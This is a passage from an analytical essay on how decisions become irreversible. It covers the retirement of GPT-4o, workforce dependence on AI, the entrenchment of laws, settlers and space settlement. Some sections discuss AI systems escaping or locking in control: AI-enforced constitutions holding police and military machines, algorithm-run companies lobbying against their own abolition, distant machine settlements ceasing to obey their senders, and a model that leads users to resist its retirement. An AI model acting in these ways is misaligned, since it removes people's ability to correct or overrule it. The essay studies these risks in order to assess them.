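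This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, though it let business customers keep GPT-4o in their own custom assistants until April. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that the protest peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said there was no equivalent replacement.

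The first protest led OpenAI to reverse the withdrawal, so the company had to pay to keep an old model running. Most of the burden of the second withdrawal fell on users, who had to rebuild routines and ways of phrasing requests that they had fitted to GPT-4o. OpenAI kept some versions available to software developers but scheduled the earliest one to be shut off on 23 October 2026. Customers would also lose versions of the listed models that they had trained further themselves, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The remaining versions are due to be shut off on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026).

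Whether the loss is reversible depends on who wants to reverse it. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete a retired model. OpenAI could therefore probably bring GPT-4o back, but its users can't, because they don't have the weights, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights. Users could then run the model themselves, and its survival would no longer depend on the company.

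The episode shows that a company can withdraw a popular model against organised opposition if it has a successor ready. It is weak evidence on whether anyone could do without AI, because people lost one model and immediately got another. The opposition also illustrates how a product can lead its users to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Some of the users who objected may also have been right that the old model served them better.

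### A withdrawal test

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would show how much AI does, but not whether people could take the work back. A withdrawal test measures how long a service could run without its AI system, how many people could still do the work, and how fast both figures are changing.

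Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week. Before it bought an AI system, 200 trained assessors decided 50 claims each. If n of them remain, then every week without the system adds 10,000 − 50n claims to the backlog. If the office can let 30,000 claims pile up before people start missing their rent, it can run for

30,000 / (10,000 − 50n)

weeks. Suppose also that a fifth of the remaining assessors leave each year and the office doesn't replace them. Each assessor can train one newcomer in six months, so the trained staff can double in that time.

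| Years since the office bought the system | Trained assessors left | Weeks it could run without the system | Weeks to retrain a full staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 82 | 5 | 33 |
| 6 | 52 | 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 21 | 3 | 84 |

After one year, the office can still survive a sudden loss of the system, because it can retrain a full staff before the backlog becomes intolerable. It loses this ability during the second year, passing the point of no return while nearly two-thirds of its old staff are still there and the system is working perfectly.

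A planned withdrawal remains possible for much longer, because the system can go on deciding claims while people retrain. Each year of delay adds about eight weeks to the retraining. After about 24 years the last trained assessor leaves, and the office would have to hire from elsewhere or relearn the job from old files. The supplier must also keep the system running during the retraining, which would take at least 17 weeks for an office in its second year. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice, although its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers a limited transition period to organisations whose work relies on an older model.

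The number of weeks the office could run is misleading by itself. It falls quickly at first and then levels off near three, because the office could last that long with no assessors. An official who watched only this figure might think that dependence had stopped growing after year 6, even though the time to retrain rose from 50 weeks to 84.

A real office would probably do worse. If faster decisions encouraged people to make 5 per cent more claims each year, the office would need 326 assessors to replace the system after ten years, instead of 200. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will soon do, so there may be fewer recruits and fewer courses to train them.

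The office can measure its own figures by having staff decide a random sample of claims by hand every few months, without seeing the system's answers. Assessors who learned the job alongside the system may apply its priorities even when it is off, so the sample should include some claims from before the system arrived. An ethics board could do the same with its old proposals. The office should also keep a separate count of assessors who decided claims before the system arrived, because that number can only fall, even if training restores the total.

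## Checking which legal arrangements can still be repealed

A city council could order its benefits office to go back to deciding claims by hand, but the office would still need trained assessors to do the work. Repealing a law can fail in a similar way. A parliament may have the right to abolish a pension scheme by a simple majority but never find that majority, because millions of people have retired expecting the scheme to pay. Entrenchment, meaning an arrangement's protection against repeal, can come from formal rules or from the interests of those who depend on the arrangement.

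### Rules that forbid repeal, and people who prevent it

Formal entrenchment is easy to find because it is written down. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Even then, an amendment cannot take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity or abolish democracy or the federal system, although its last article allows for the German people to adopt a new constitution.

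*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls the other kind functional entrenchment. In an example borrowed by the paper, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good. American legislatures can't pass unrepealable laws, but this one can replace the park's concrete paths with gravel, so that anyone who wants the cyclists back has to pay for new paths.

Legal arrangements usually become hard to repeal because of how they affect people. Before the US government introduced Social Security pensions in 1935, older Americans were not a powerful political group. The pensions gave them a benefit to defend, along with the money and organisations to defend it. Congress could still repeal the programme like any other statute, but politicians hardly dare to touch it. Tariffs can also become harder to repeal over time. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider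 observed in 1935 that protected industries grow and fight for the tariff, while the firms it harms run short of money or close, which leaves fewer opponents to campaign for repeal.

President Roosevelt wanted Social Security to be impossible to scrap, but Levinson and Sachs accept that politicians don't always foresee that a policy will become hard to scrap. The sociologist Paul Starr, interviewed by DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, also distinguishes deliberate entrenchment from the kind that grows out of a policy's effects. In a passage that the political scientist Alan Wolfe quotes in *The Eternal Power Elite*, Starr compares much of society to the winding streets of an old city. Nobody remembers why they run as they do, but people are used to them, and it would cost too much to tear them up.

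It takes time for people to come to depend on a law. Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of the most important parts of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Some of those parts had never taken effect. They were probably easiest to repeal at that stage, because nobody could have been relying on benefits that had not yet arrived.

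Trying to put a question beyond politics can also backfire. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, which state legislatures could not remove. Wolfe argued that opponents resented losing their say as well as abortion itself, and that their anger might one day defeat the ruling. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. Starr warns that an institution may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has yet attacked it, so *Roe*'s 49-year survival was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

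### Prohibition and the Energy Charter Treaty

The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, banned making and selling alcoholic drinks in the United States. It had nearly the strongest formal protection available, since any 13 of the 48 states could block its repeal. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored it, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states ratified the repeal in December 1933.

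Few respectable people or businesses depended on Prohibition. Bootleggers gained most from it, but they could not easily lobby Congress to keep it. Many of its opponents remained, including breweries that had survived by selling ice cream or alcohol-free beer, and most adults could remember drinking legally. The Depression then made the jobs and tax revenue from alcohol more attractive. Congress also sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, where rural supporters of the ban were often overrepresented. Because these causes coincided, it is hard to say which mattered most.

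Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty is formally much easier. Countries began signing it in 1994, largely to encourage Western investment in the energy industries of the former Soviet bloc. The treaty lets foreign energy investors seek compensation from an international tribunal if a government treats them in a way it forbids. Any country may leave on a year's notice, but investments made before it leaves stay protected for another 20 years.

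Italy gave notice at the end of 2014 that it was leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, and left on 1 January 2016. Later that month it refused Rockhopper, a British company, permission to produce oil off its Adriatic coast, because a new law banned drilling near the shore. Rockhopper brought a claim, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty. Investors who were in Italy before 2016 can still bring claims until 2036.

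Italy can still ban drilling, but the treaty makes a ban more expensive, and a government can work out in advance how long that will last. A country that wants to be free of investors' claims by 2050 has to give notice by 2029, even if it doesn't plan to close any oil fields until the 2040s. If it misses that date, withdrawing will no longer be enough to meet its goal, though an agreement with other members might be. In 2024, the European Union and all but one of its member states declared that the 20-year clause does not cover claims by investors from one member state against another member state.

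A constitutional ban was repealed within 15 years, while a treaty that any country may leave can bind a departing country for 21 years after it gives notice. The main difference was who stood to lose. Energy investors could prove their losses and had a tribunal to hear them, while bootleggers had no claim they could make in public. The group protected by the treaty stops growing on the day a country leaves, whereas a pension scheme gains new dependants every year.

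### Powers that nobody meant to grant

A legal power can exist for years before anyone notices it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that US law already lets software control a company that has no human members. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose founders can write most of its internal rules. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides, transfers the system's hardware and software to the company, then resigns. If this works, the AI system can own property, make contracts and go to court through the company. Legislators made LLCs this flexible for people who wanted freedom to arrange their own business affairs.

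A model statute used by several states dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) offers a way around this. The founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member but no human members. A founder could also keep human members who are powerless. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 scattered members, where any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have taken a small payment to always vote no.

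*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) disputes this reading of the statutes. According to Bayern, Scherer relies largely on definitions, such as New York's description of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and thinks courts would reject such a strange result. Bayern replies that New York's statute allows an LLC to go without members for a time, so the definition can't settle the matter. Bayern seems right about this, but it doesn't follow that a court would let the arrangement last for ever.

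Bayern says legislatures could repeal these statutes. LoPucki replies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that repeal by one state would achieve little, because states compete for company registrations and generally let the state where a company is registered govern its internal affairs. If 49 states banned companies without human controllers, founders could register in the fiftieth. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* extends Bayern's argument to German, Swiss and British law, so founders might also be able to register abroad.

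Regulators would also struggle to find such companies. LoPucki cites researchers who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set companies up, and almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. LoPucki adds that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, so companies run by algorithms could campaign against their own abolition.

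Congress has more power here than any single state. LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to make companies reveal their owners, but it passed a law requiring this in 2021. In 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The states acting separately may therefore already be past their point of no return, while Congress is not. The Treasury's exemption suggests that Congress may find it harder to keep a reform in force than to pass one.

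Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws denying that AI systems can be legal persons, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth. A later legislature can repeal these laws like any ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the legal position in claiming that every such law closes the question permanently. Such a law becomes hard to repeal only if people come to rely on it, for example by building businesses that would be unprofitable if AI systems had rights.

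These laws may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature comes closer to blocking it, since it would also bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers of any legal entity. But an AI system could still control a company registered in another state.

Companies gained the constitutional right to equal protection without a reasoned decision. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws. In 1886, in a tax dispute with Santa Clara County, California, the Southern Pacific Railroad argued before the US Supreme Court that this covered companies. The Court ruled for the railroad on a narrower ground, about how its fences were taxed. But the Court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, added a headnote, a summary printed above the opinion. In it he recorded Chief Justice Morrison Waite's remark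 that all the justices thought the amendment covered companies and did not want to hear argument about it. Headnotes have no legal force, and Waite had left it to Davis whether to mention the remark. Three years later, the Court cited the case as having decided the question. LoPucki also cites it when listing the rights that a company run by an algorithm would have.

Davis's headnote reported what the justices apparently believed, and one of them, Stephen Field, had already ruled the same way in a lower court. Companies might have gained their rights without it. David's standard for path dependence requires evidence that another path was open, and here that evidence is weak. It is clearer that the headnote let everyone avoid giving reasons for the right, and those reasons might have limited it. When Justice Hugo Black argued in 1938 that the amendment did not cover companies, courts had assumed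 for half a century that it did.

### When AI enforces the rule

James Madison feared that constitutional rights would be mere "parchment barriers", and Levinson and Sachs agree that a legal rule lasts only if enough people with power support it. Even a clause that forbids its own amendment needs judges who will apply it and officials who will obey them. Because legal rules depend on people, there have always been informal ways to repeal them. Courts can reinterpret a text, and American courts have reinterpreted the Constitution more often than the states have amended it. Police can also stop enforcing a law, and soldiers can refuse to defend a government.

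An AI-enforced constitution could close these routes to repeal, because it would not need human supporters to stay in force. The steps below come from MacAskill's Forethought essay, with the addition of surveillance, which Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might use.

| Step | Route to repeal that it closes | Could it follow from temporary or routine measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Make enforcing the constitution an AI system's goal | Judges reinterpret the text | Hardly, since somebody must choose the goal |
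| Give the system control of police and military machines | Officials and soldiers refuse orders | Yes, if governments automate to save money or meet an emergency |
| Watch for rival forces and dangerous weapons | Opponents organise a revolt | Yes, as protection against terrorism |
| Store copies in many places | Opponents destroy the system | Yes, as ordinary backups |
| Check later versions against the original | The system's aims drift | Partly, since developers test new versions anyway |

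Most of these steps have ordinary uses, and a government could take them one at a time without planning a permanent regime. The first step and the decision to let the original version overrule everyone alive are harder to take by accident. A government would need less planning to reach a weaker result, in which its leaders could still change the law but nobody else could. Once it no longer needed its public's cooperation, it might be impossible to remove, even if no AI system had a constitution as its goal.

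Finnveden and colleagues add that values might stabilise with little deliberate effort. This could happen in a world where no major technologies are left to invent, people no longer die of old age, and developers can easily give AI systems any lasting goal. The systems would also have to be equally good at gaining resources and influence whatever their final goals, so that competition did not favour some values over others. People might want the first three conditions for reasons unrelated to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest only that this combination is plausible, and values might still not stabilise if people kept changing their minds during their very long lives.

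Temporary measures matter most for MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders use each period of secure power to gain a longer one. He expects rapid AI progress to bring dangers, such as easily made biological weapons, that would give governments good reasons for emergency surveillance. That surveillance would also help them stay in office. The leaders need not intend permanent rule at the start, because it is enough that at each stage they prefer to keep power a while longer. He also suggests that a world that first agreed on only a few minimal moral rules might add to them in the same way.

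Suppose the leaders have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that the risk halves in each later round, to 2.5 per cent over the next twenty years, 1.25 per cent over the next forty, and so on. Their chance of never losing power is then

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90

or about 90 per cent. Roughly half of the total risk to their rule falls in the first ten years and three-quarters in the first thirty. Opponents who wait for the emergency to end before they object may therefore let their best chance pass. The halving is an assumption, though, and with a constant risk the leaders would eventually fall.

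An assessor could look for signs that repeal is becoming harder, such as emergency powers that the government has renewed more than once, or courts and armed forces that have come to depend on systems it controls. An expiry clause would help only if somebody outside the government could enforce it.

Treaties between governments could also become harder to repeal. MacAskill thinks two countries might both want a treaty enforced by AI, to avoid the damage of conflict, and that such a treaty need not be permanent. Italy could leave the Energy Charter Treaty because the treaty had an exit clause, and it could refuse to pay an award if it was willing to accept the consequences. But if two countries' military systems enforced a treaty, neither country could simply refuse to comply, so they would have to agree on a way out before they switched the systems on.

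### Who can repeal it, and who would lose

An assessor should first find out who can repeal an arrangement and by what majority. The constitution does not always specify this. Five Supreme Court justices were enough to end the right to abortion recognized in *Roe*, although ending it by amendment would have needed 38 states. The assessor should then ask who would lose from repeal and how fast that group is growing.

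A simple model combines these answers. Suppose everyone who depends on a rule votes to keep it, and 80 per cent of everyone else votes to repeal it. If a share d of voters depends on the rule, repeal gets 0.8(1 − d) of the vote. Suppose also that d starts at 4 per cent.

| Majority needed for repeal | Repeal fails once dependants exceed | Years until then at 10% growth a year | Years until then at 20% growth a year |
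|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.5% | 23 | 12 |
| Two-thirds | 16.7% | 15 | 8 |
| Three-quarters | 6.3% | 5 | 2 |

A rule that needs a simple majority for repeal becomes safe from repeal after 12 years if the number of its dependants grows by 20 per cent a year. A rule that needs a two-thirds majority takes 15 years if the number grows by 10 per cent a year. An assessor who looked only at the required majority would think the first rule was easier to repeal.

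People who really depend on a legal arrangement may have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. They have more reason to vote than people who would gain a little from repeal, and they may have much more money. Starr notes that in 1860 American slaveholders had more money invested in the people they enslaved than the country had invested in railways and manufacturing together. Slaveholders were a minority even in the South, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

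The 80 per cent support for repeal among people who don't depend on the rule can also fall as they get used to it. If it fell to 60 per cent, repeal could no longer win a simple majority once dependants exceeded 16.7 per cent, rather than 37.5 per cent. An assessor should therefore survey dependants and non-dependants separately. If support for repeal is falling in both groups, the assessor can also ask whether people who remember the earlier arrangement have changed their minds.

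## Checking what the settlement of land and space fixes

A vote on repeal requires people to agree on who may vote. Settlement can change who that is, because the people who move into a territory and raise children there become the public that decides its later laws and customs. The first arrivals may only be choosing where to farm or which church to build, but their choices can shape what a much larger population later takes for granted.

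In 1973 the American geographer Wilbur Zelinsky called this the doctrine of first effective settlement. Saint-Andre's *The Anglosphere in America* quotes his statement of it. According to the doctrine, when people settle an empty territory, or drive out those who lived there, the first group to build a self-sustaining society has a crucial effect on the later culture, however small the group. Zelinsky thought that a few hundred colonists, or even a few score, could matter more than tens of thousands of immigrants a few generations later. The word "effective" excludes failed colonies such as Walter Raleigh's in what is now North Carolina.

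### Why the first settlers might count for more

Descent alone can't explain the doctrine. If a founding population of 300 grows by 3 per cent a year, it reaches about 5,800 after a century, and 30,000 immigrants arriving together would outnumber it five to one. The founders' customs survive only if newcomers adopt them.

Suppose that immigrants equal to 4 per cent of the population arrive every year for the next 50 years, on top of natural growth, and that each takes ten years to adopt the local customs. About 94,000 people arrive altogether, 16 times the number of founders' descendants at the start, but those who have not yet adopted the customs never exceed 28 per cent of the population. At 10 per cent a year, they would soon become a majority, and it would no longer be clear who was adopting whose customs. The advantage of being first therefore depends on how fast others arrive and how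 fast they assimilate, both of which an assessor can measure.

A culture can also last because of the place rather than its founders. Zelinsky observed that the Europeans who went to America were mostly young, disproportionately male, and unusually likely to belong to dissenting churches. He acknowledged that the conditions of early American life might have produced the same culture whoever had come, but he thought it more likely that the settlers and the conditions had both contributed. If the conditions alone produced the culture, the founders' values did not determine which culture developed.

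### The American frontier

In 2020, the economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse published a large test of a related idea, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 argument that frontier life made Americans individualistic. They used censuses from 1790 to 1890 to trace the frontier, defined as the line where population density fell to two people per square mile, and counted the decades each county had spent near it while still thinly populated. Long after the frontier had closed, counties that had spent more decades near it had more opposition to redistribution and more children with uncommon first names, which the economists took as a sign of individualism.

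They attributed the pattern partly to the kind of people who moved to the frontier and partly to the rewards of self-reliance there. The study is thus evidence that early conditions can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that a different first group would have had different effects. Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis* describes historians' hostile reaction to the paper on Twitter and mentions that Fiszbein replied to many of their comments.

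A more serious objection is that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a map of almost anything in the past may match a map of almost anything today. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) ran trials with 250 simulated towns scattered over a square. They gave each town two random values, one "historical" and one "modern". Nearby towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. Researchers usually accept a link when its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2, which should happen by chance in roughly 5 per cent of trials. It happened in 38 per cent of these trials, and in 8 per cent the t-statistic was above 4.

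Conley and Kelly then re-examined one main result from each of 30 well-known studies of historical persistence, including the link between frontier experience and uncommon names across 2,040 counties.

| Method | Probability of so strong a link by chance |
|---|---|
| The original regression | Below 0.1% |
| Simple north–south and east–west trends added | Below 0.1% |
| Flexible geographical trends, with counties grouped into four large regions | 16% |
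| Separate estimates for four regions, compared with results from artificial data | 6% |

The first two figures are unreliable. When Conley and Kelly replaced frontier experience with random patterns that were just as clustered, about 30 per cent of these were also significant. Kelly explains in *The standard errors of persistence* that a geographic pattern in a regression's errors is another warning sign. Even after the flexible trends were included, the frontier study's errors had the strongest such pattern of any that Conley and Kelly measured.

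The stricter methods can easily miss a real effect, because with only four regions to compare, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant. When Conley and Kelly estimated the frontier effect separately in each region, the average was 0.14, with a range of uncertainty from −0.03 to 0.31. The effect might therefore be zero or twice the average, and they stress that they have not disproved it.

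Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level under their main method. One linked how much people trust each other today to how far their traditional tales punish tricksters. In 18 of the 27 studies they could divide by region, at least one region showed the opposite effect. Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, had earlier checked 25 studies for geographical trends and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

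In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) defends this field of research, to which he has contributed several studies. He accepts that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or search their data until something looks significant, but he questions the critiques and concludes that persistence is real. The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) offer software for detecting and correcting one form of the problem.

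Kelly's side has the stronger statistical argument, so an assessor shouldn't treat a correlation between an old map and a new one as proof that the first settlers fixed anything. But the doctrine could still be true in many places where the data are too clustered to show it. Studying when persistence breaks down, as Voth suggests, may be more useful, because the reversal of a settlement can show what had kept it in place.

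### The departure from Algeria

France invaded Algeria in 1830. By the 1950s about a million people of European descent lived there, roughly a tenth of the population. Many came from families that had been there for generations, and they had their own farms, schools and newspapers. By most standards their society could sustain itself, but more than 600,000 of them left in 1962, the year Algeria became independent, and most of the others followed over the next few years.

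The reversal took a war of more than seven years. Most historians estimate that several hundred thousand Algerians died, while the Algerian government's figure is 1.5 million. The French army also forced about two million villagers out of their homes and into camps. The peace agreement of March 1962 promised protection to settlers who stayed, but few trusted it after months of bombings and killings, many of them by settlers who wanted to wreck the agreement.

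Independence ended settler rule but did not bring back the Algeria of 1830. French law had broken up much of the land that families and tribes once held in common. The new government put the settlers' abandoned farms under state-controlled workers' committees instead of returning them to the descendants of earlier owners. Officials and universities went on using French for decades, and Algeria kept the borders that France had drawn. Algerians were able to remove the colonial government, but restoring the old forms of landholding would have required records, customs and communities that no longer existed.

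The settlement remained reversible for two reasons. The settlers had taken much of the best land, but most people in Algeria were still Algerians. The settlers also relied on an army that answered to Paris, so they could not hold the country once the French government had decided to leave.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows why this second condition matters. White settlers there were only about a twentieth of the population, but they had their own armed forces. In 1965 they declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule. Britain kept its legal authority over Rhodesia but had lost the practical means to use it. British sanctions failed to bring the settlers down quickly, partly because South Africa helped them, and they kept power for another 14 years, until a guerrilla war made their position hopeless.

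### If star systems are easy to defend

Settlers beyond the solar system would have no neighbours who could fight a guerrilla war. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that this could make the first allocation of star systems permanent, if defending a system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

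The rule for sharing out the stars would then matter a great deal. If stars go to whoever reaches them first, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins will take nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. A procedure based on some principle might do better, but a mistaken principle would last as long as a good one. MacAskill adds that settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress, because sending small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy would probably use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

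The argument holds only if defence stays easier than attack until there are no more weapons to invent. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only for a time. In space a defender would have a star's energy and could spread its machines over billions of kilometres, whereas an attacker would have to send everything across light years. But the defender might get little warning. A projectile that leaves a star ten light years away at 99 per cent of light speed arrives only 37 days after the light from its launch. An attacker that could destroy a star system but not occupy it might still make the owner give it up by threatening to destroy it. Nobody knows enough about such weapons to say which side would have the advantage.

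A new settlement would also be weak at first, so arriving first would secure a system only if the lead were long enough. If a group's machines double in number every month and it arrives a year before its rival, it will have about 4,000 times as many as it started with when the rival lands. With a lead of only a month, it will have twice as many, and the rival might win.

Even a perfect defence only protects against outsiders. The owners might change their minds, or the machines that run a distant system might stop obeying the people who sent them. Defence dominance fixes who gets to decide, but those people's values could still drift unless they also used something like an AI-enforced constitution.

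### Recalling a probe

Suppose that a group launches a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light and regrets it a year later. It sends a radio signal ordering the probe not to build anything. After t years the probe is 0.99t light years away and the signal is t − 1 light years away, so the signal catches up when

t − 1 = 0.99t

which gives t = 100. The order arrives a century after departure, 99 light years from home, although only about 14 years have passed on board. The senders wait another 99 years for a reply.

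More generally, if a probe travels at a fraction v of light speed, a signal sent d years after it leaves will catch it d/(1 − v) years after the probe's departure. If the signal is sent one year after the probe, it catches the probe two years after departure at half the speed of light, and a thousand years after departure at 99.9 per cent.

The probe may reach its destination before the signal does. To arrive first at a star D light years away, the signal has to leave within D(1/v − 1) years of the launch, where v is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

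| Destination | Distance in light years | Time allowed for sending a recall |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 4.2 | About 2 weeks |
| A star 100 light years away | 100 | About 1 year |
| The centre of the Milky Way | 26,000 | About 260 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | About 25,000 years |

The senders have least time to reconsider the nearest targets, which they would probably settle first.

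However, arrival need not be the point of no return. MacAskill suggests that the probes could build radio telescopes at their destination to receive further instructions. The senders could then order a settlement to stop even centuries after it was founded, but that settlement and any others it had founded since would all have to obey. Suppose that each settlement spends ten years building and then sends probes to stars ten light years further out. These stops slow the frontier to about half the speed of light. A recall sent a century after the first launch would catch up with the frontier about a century later, by which time the machines could have reached roughly 9,000 star systems. If each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them would obey is about 1 in 8,000, and a single refusal might be enough for the expansion to continue.

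The machines would probably share a design, so their failures might not be independent. In that case, either nearly all of them would follow later orders or nearly all would fail to. The senders' point of no return might therefore come before launch, when they decide how the machines will treat later orders. That decision would be a line in a specification and might attract much less attention than the launch.

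### How an allocation could form without a decision

Nearer to Earth, governments and companies could divide up the useful places before anyone had agreed on how to share them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space by any means, but it does not specify who owns what a company digs up. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. A 1979 treaty would have required countries to set up shared rules for the Moon's resources, but none of the three countries that have launched their own astronauts has ratified it.

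The United States and seven other countries signed a set of principles called the Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 50 countries have now joined. The accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones. A country tells others where it is working and what interference it fears, and they agree to consult it before operating there. The zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than the work requires.

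This is sensible, because a rocket landing beside a laboratory could wreck it with flying dust. But some places on the Moon are scarce, such as the few ridges near its south pole that are in sunlight for most of the year and close to craters that probably hold ice. Suppose that a ridge is 4 kilometres long and each base needs a safety zone 2 kilometres across, so that two bases fill it. If their operators keep extending their work, a third country will find no room, although nobody has claimed any territory and every zone was lawful. An assessor who counted only claims of sovereignty would miss this. It would be better to record what share of each scarce site is still open to newcomers, and how often operators have renewed their zones.

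Launch capacity affects who gets to space first. In an episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* introduced in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The 99 per cent figure is a forecast. They also consider whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond, such as by jamming or hacking satellites or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability for space dominance but hold back from using it.

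Even without hostile intent, a lead of that size would last for some time. If rivals have 1 per cent of capacity and double it every year, while American capacity doubles every two years, they need about 13 years to catch up. During that time the leader could take the best orbits and lunar sites just by arriving first. Parrack and Davidson list other advantages of going first, including more chances to learn from failure and the use of material that nobody has to launch from Earth. The last could matter most for reversibility, because a country that can build in space from what it finds there can keep expanding despite the launch limits that still slow other countries.

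### What to establish before a settlement sustains itself

An assessor should first work out how long a settlement would survive if supplies stopped. The total amount it imports is a poor guide, because a lunar base might make 98 per cent of what it uses by weight and still depend on Earth for computer chips and medicines. If the base has enough food for 40 months but enough spare airlock seals for only eight, the relevant figure is eight months. If that figure rises every year, the government that supplies the base is losing control over it.

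The assessor could not learn this from the legal position. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and they keep jurisdiction over the objects they register, with no time limit. Britain also had continuing legal authority over Rhodesia. The assessor should ask who could actually order a settlement to change course, what would happen if it refused, and whether anyone has tested this. The senders of a machine settlement could order a working base on the Moon to halt for a month and see whether it did. If it did, that would be reassuring about bases within reach, but less so about machines that nobody could punish or repair.

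Governments that sent nothing are in the weakest position. They can't cut off supplies they never provided, and a settlement that can defend itself doesn't need their consent. Their influence depends on terms the senders accept beforehand, such as reserving part of each scarce site for latecomers or giving later arrivals an equal vote. The senders can impose these terms only while the settlement still needs their shipments.

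## Checking whether a disappearing way of life could be revived

After independence, Algeria could not bring back shared landholding because the communities that had practised it were gone. People can restore a way of life only if some of them still know how to live it, or can find out.

When a fishing village gives up fishing, it loses the people who fish, and with them skills that nobody wrote down, such as how to read the water over a sandbank. It also loses the setting in which certain acts made sense. Outsiders lose a working example they could judge their own lives against.

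The loss of the setting is the hardest to see. The philosopher Jonathan Lear examined it in *Radical Hope* (2006), a book about the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern Great Plains and fought their neighbours for hunting grounds. Charles Taylor's review in The New York Review of Books explains that a Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", for example by planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. Near the end of the nineteenth century, the buffalo disappeared and the US government pressed the Crow onto a reservation. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but without war between tribes it marked no boundary, so he could not even try and fail to count coups. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said that after the buffalo left, "nothing happened". Lear suggests he may have meant that nothing could count as an important event any longer by the standards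 the Crow had lived by.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear treats two kinds of loss as one. A way of life can become impossible while people still long for it, as they might for someone who has died. It can also become unintelligible, as when someone falls out of love and can't see what the attraction was. Anyone judging the chances of a revival needs to know which has happened, because people may work to restore a life they miss but not one they can't understand.

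In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave outsiders a reason to care whether a way of life disappears. He argued that because people are fallible, there should be different "experiments of living" that show in practice what each way of life is worth. A written description is a weaker test, because readers can't question the people who live that way or watch how their elderly fare. If every town relies on paid care for the elderly, residents will struggle to learn whether the older custom of family care was as hard on daughters as they have heard.

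### Languages as a measurable case

Nobody keeps a world register of ways of life, but linguists keep one of languages, which are much easier to count. A language is a rough proxy for a way of life, because people can keep their language and give up most of their customs, or the reverse.

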